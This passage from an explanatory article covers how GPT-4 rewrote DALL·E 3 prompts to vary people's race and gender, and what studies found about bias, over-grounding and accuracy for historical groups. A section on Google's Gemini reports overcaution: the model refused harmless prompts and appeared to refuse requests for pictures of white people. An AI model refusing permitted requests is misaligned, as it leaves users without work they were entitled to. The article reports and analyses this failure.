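A classifier supplies the harm score, and CLIP measures the match. β sets how much the user's request counts. If it is too low, the rewriter can get a high reward for a harmless picture of something else. The researchers report that their method produced safer pictures than text-only rewriting did, and that the pictures matched what users wanted about as closely.

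Rewriting may also make failures less serious. *A Safety Report*, which compares several companies' AI models, includes a test of Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It describes Nano Banana Pro as modifying prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream relies more on blocking. Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 40%. When a prompt got past Seedream's filters, the model tended to draw something highly toxic or disturbing instead of a milder version. But the models differ in many other ways, so rewriting may not account for the 12-point gap.

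## Specifying gender and ethnicity

During the trial of the DALL·E 3 prototype, OpenAI found that most of the people in early users' pictures looked white, young and female, and that the pictures generally tended toward a Western point of view. A prompt such as "a portrait of a veterinarian" doesn't specify race, gender or age, so the image model draws the kind of face its training made most likely.

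Before training, OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for sexual images because its filtering had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. After the trial, it also tuned GPT-4's rewriting to describe people in more varied ways.

### Filling in what the user left open

OpenAI uses the term "grounding" for adding specific attributes to a prompt so that the image model has less to fill in. For example, changing "a cat dancing to music" to "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies the color of the cat and the mood of the scene. GPT-4 was supposed to add attributes only where they were missing. It would add a gender and an ethnicity to a request for a doctor, but should leave a request for a Korean woman unchanged.

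When a prompt described only some of the people in a scene, the description sometimes affected how DALL·E 3 drew the others. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, and specified only the guitarist's ethnicity. DALL·E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too when the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, but it did not match her ethnicity to his when the prompt described him as African.

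The extracted instructions that Willison quoted in October 2023 required GPT-4 to state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms". Under these instructions, people in the same occupation should not all have the same gender or race. GPT-4 could use the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three. It was not to change the number of people, the origins of fictional characters, or anyone who would not be visible in the picture.

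OpenAI soon made the rule more specific. *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, a web page with dated copies of the instructions, includes a version from 7 November 2023 that bans "various" and "diverse". It also requires GPT-4 to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", and gives Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples. Since Caucasian and White usually mean the same thing, an even choice among those six would make a third of the people white. The examples omit East Asian, although GPT-4 was free to use other descents.

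### How well the instructions worked

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with the original system prompt and with a version tuned to reduce bias, each with and without a second language model that revised the prompts GPT-4 had rewritten. It scored each setup by combining accuracy on several tasks that represented OpenAI's ideal behavior.

| Second rewriting model | Score with the original system prompt | Score with the tuned system prompt |
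|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt raised the score by only 3.2 points. Adding a second model to the tuned version raised it by another 11.3 points with GPT-4, or 13.1 with GPT-3.5, an older model that OpenAI had trained further for this task. OpenAI still released the tuned version without a second model, which scored 64.0, citing "latency, performance, and user experience trade-offs". A second rewrite would have made users wait longer for every picture.

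The scores can only be compared with each other, so 64.0 does not mean that GPT-4 handled 64% of prompts correctly. OpenAI's tests for demographic bias checked the rewritten prompts, not the finished pictures, and measured whether GPT-4 added gender and race where it should and how often it chose each gender and race. OpenAI published sample pictures from before and after the tuning, but no figures for how much the people in them changed.

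Outside research suggests that this kind of rewriting can work. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), researchers generated four pictures from each of 14 job prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Eight of the prompts produced no women and four produced no men. The researchers then had different language models rewrite the prompts. The number of prompts that still produced nobody of the underrepresented gender was zero with Claude, one with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama.

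With four pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce about one such failure in 14 even if both genders were equally likely. ChatGPT and Claude therefore did about as well as this test could show. The researchers found that these two models usually described visible features, while the weaker ones often just added the word "diverse". That supports OpenAI's decision to ban the word and ask for direct descriptions.

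Attributes in a prompt can also affect a picture in unintended ways. In one experiment in *DebiasPI* (2025), researchers gave DALL·E 3 lists of races, or of genders and races, to use in its pictures. In 93 of 200 cases it drew two panels, one of a person before career success and one after. Both panels were supposed to show the same person, but in 14 pictures the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter.

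### Over-grounding

GPT-4 sometimes added attributes that a request did not need. OpenAI calls this "over-grounding" and says it was a particular problem in early versions. One of its examples is a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes. The rewritten prompt adds two human onlookers among the potato citizens: a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. The later instruction to adjust only human descriptions might not have prevented this, because GPT-4 had invented the humans.

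Even a reasonable addition to a prompt can change more than the person it describes. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The added word changed both his appearance and the blurred scenery behind him. This is consistent with Jahani and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 often altered what people meant.

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) examined 1,030 prompts that OpenAI's API had rewritten for DALL·E 3. The original prompts covered people from 206 countries and territories in five situations: cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. A request for a Saudi couple cooking at home became one for a Middle-Eastern couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric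 patterns.

The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewritten prompts about cooking but only 1% of those about laptops. It appeared in 50.3% of the prompts for pictures that showed traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of the others. The second gap is partly due to the subject, because cooking prompts often mention traditional food and cooking pictures often show traditional clothes.

Comparing pictures within the two sports avoids much of this problem. In those sports, the word appeared in 23.2% of the prompts for pictures of people in impractical clothes, such as formal or traditional dress, and in 4.7% of the other prompts. The rewriting therefore probably contributed to the stereotypes, but other causes are possible. Traditional clothing also appeared in 26% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose API did not return any rewritten prompts, compared with 31% of those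 from DALL·E 3.

### Pictures of historical groups

Varying the people in a picture makes most sense when many different people would fit the request, but it can produce a false picture when the request refers to a particular group in history. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark that measures this problem. It has 600 test cases about race, each naming a historical event and a group of its participants. The researchers used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to determine which racial groups were involved.

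They asked DALL·E 3 to draw representative members of each group, and a classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories. The accuracy score for a picture was:

accuracy = (categories correctly shown + categories correctly left out) ÷ 7

If an event involved only white and Black people, for example, a picture that also showed an East Asian person would be right about six of the seven categories and score 86%. The researchers then added a phrase asking for people from diverse racial groups and tried several ways to limit the loss of accuracy.

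| Added to the prompt | Accuracy on race |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.90% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.63% |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% |
| Diversity phrase and facts recalled by a language model | 66.09% |
| Diversity phrase and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55% |

The diversity phrase lowered the score by about eight percentage points, and adding retrieved facts raised it above its original level. A second phrase, which stated that people of any skin color or race could belong to the group, gave similar results, with 56.39% alone and 69.46% with retrieved facts.

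The researchers also counted the racial categories in each picture. Without a diversity phrase, DALL·E 3 showed on average about 1.3 more categories than the historical record supported. The first diversity phrase raised this excess to 2.0, and retrieved facts lowered it to 1.0. A rewriter that looks up the history first can therefore avoid much of the error, but the lookup takes time, and OpenAI left out a second rewrite partly to save time.

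Wan and colleagues took both phrases from earlier research, so their results do not measure OpenAI's own rule. They also used the API, where OpenAI rewrote every prompt, so OpenAI's additions may already have affected the pictures made without a diversity phrase. The scores are also approximate, because a classifier can only estimate race from a drawn face and some of the historical labels may be wrong. Two volunteers who checked 100 of the race cases judged 92.5% of those labels correct.

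The same problem became a public controversy in February 2024, when Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo reported in *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the generation of pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature, as Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

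Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes two causes given by Raghavan, a Google senior vice president. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. OpenAI's rule partly guarded against the first mistake by requiring GPT-4 to keep the intent of the original prompt, but it had no explicit exception for historical groups.

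### The end of the rule in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already removed its diversity rule from ChatGPT's instructions by then. In *How ChatGPT Has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (2024), Conitzer and Leben report that Leben extracted a copy of the instructions, dated 16 December 2023, that still contained the rule. About a month later, Conitzer found that the rule was gone. He asked for pictures of basketball players and scientists "hanging out" and saw that the removal had obviously affected who appeared in them.

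Conitzer and Leben do not know why OpenAI removed the rule. The reaction to Gemini cannot have been the reason, because Google did not launch its feature until February. They note that the remaining instructions were mostly about artists, public figures and copyrighted characters, and seemed intended to keep OpenAI out of legal trouble.

The rule is also missing from the copies dated 20 February and 3 October 2024 in *System Prompt of ChatGPT*. It is still missing from a copy dated 7 March 2025, which The Tech Oracle's *Leaked System Prompt of ChatGPT 4.5* reposted from Reddit. A repost is weaker evidence, but this one is more believable because its rules for DALL·E are almost identical to those in the October copy.

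These dates matter because OpenAI published a comparison of DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o's new image generator on 25 March 2025. It used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", which leave race and gender open, and ran each one 20 times. The results for pictures of one person were:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
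| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied overall, although East Asian people appeared less often. Both systems produced mostly pictures of men, whereas early users of DALL·E 3 had received mostly pictures of women. Those users wrote their own requests, so the difference may come from the prompts.

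The last row suggests that DALL·E 3 associated particular prompts with particular genders. If every prompt had the same 14% chance of producing a woman, only about 5% of prompts (0.86²⁰) would have produced 20 men in a row. Around 95% would have produced both genders, but only 35% did. The women must have been concentrated in some of the prompts, while many others produced only men. This problem could persist even if the overall numbers were balanced, for example if every nurse were a woman and every engineer a man.

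OpenAI says the chat model called DALL·E 3 as a tool in this test, so the test probably ran through ChatGPT. Since the rule was no longer in ChatGPT's instructions by then, the 90% and 86% are most likely results for DALL·E 3 without it. OpenAI does not publish the instructions it used, and there are no comparable figures from 2023, so the comparison cannot show whether the rule worked.

In the API, the rewriting apparently continued to specify people's ethnicity after OpenAI dropped that rule from ChatGPT. In the API prompts that Alsudais collected in 2025, the rewriting added "diverse" more often than any other word, and labels such as "Caucasian", "Hispanic" and "African" were common. ChatGPT's rule had banned the word "diverse", so its frequent use also suggests that the API had different instructions.

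OpenAI also tested prompts with a historically fixed or otherwise obvious answer, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the pictures matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced more varied people when the prompt left room for variety. OpenAI planned to improve it further by adding more diverse examples to its training, which would not require changing users' prompts.

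### Choosing a default

The case for correcting the image model is that it already has a default, which nobody chose on its merits. Users who ask for a doctor and get a white man nine times out of ten have not asked for that either. Conitzer and Leben use the example of doctors in the United States to compare what a company could do instead:

- Give each of the five racial groups in the US Census an equal chance, which would make 20% of the doctors Black.
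- Match the US population, which would make 14% of them Black.
- Match the medical profession as it is, which would make 6% of them Black.
- Make no correction, in which case the share might be even lower than 6%, if Black doctors are rarer in the training pictures than in real life.

Conitzer and Leben consider the second and third options the best candidates, depending on whether pictures should reflect the world as it ought to be or as it is. Giving each group an equal chance of appearing, as OpenAI chose to do in late 2023, could give 20% of the people pictured a trait that only 1% of the population has. But they acknowledge that someone could defend overrepresenting such a group to compensate for past unfairness.

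All of these percentages are for the United States, and a user in Nairobi or Seoul has no reason to want them. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its choice might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". Its target has also changed. For DALL·E 2, it wanted pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population, and for DALL·E 3 it later asked for equal probability. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that there was no single correct balance and that it wanted pictures to eventually reflect the user's location. That would suit many everyday requests, but not, for example, one from a teacher in Oslo who needs a picture of a market in Lagos.

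Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting users choose the target distribution of groups in the pictures. A user can ask for an equal distribution, one based on national or global statistics, or one of their own. If the choice depends on statistics, a language model looks for them and reports its sources and confidence. The model then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the groups to match the target. In their example for doctors, the target is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.

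To check the result, they add up the squared differences between the share of each group in the pictures, p, and its share in the target, q:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts on four image models, including DALL·E 2 but not DALL·E 3, and found that skin tones generally shifted toward the chosen target. They calculated the error, which is zero for a perfect match, only for targets defined by skin tone, because nobody can reliably tell a person's race from a picture.

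Unlike OpenAI's rule, this makes the choice visible, but it still needs a default. Many people will never set a target, and the system then uses global statistics, or equal shares of six skin types if it finds no reliable figures. It also needs several pictures to match a target. By February 2024, ChatGPT's instructions allowed only one picture per request, and a picture of one doctor can't reflect a target such as 6% Black doctors.
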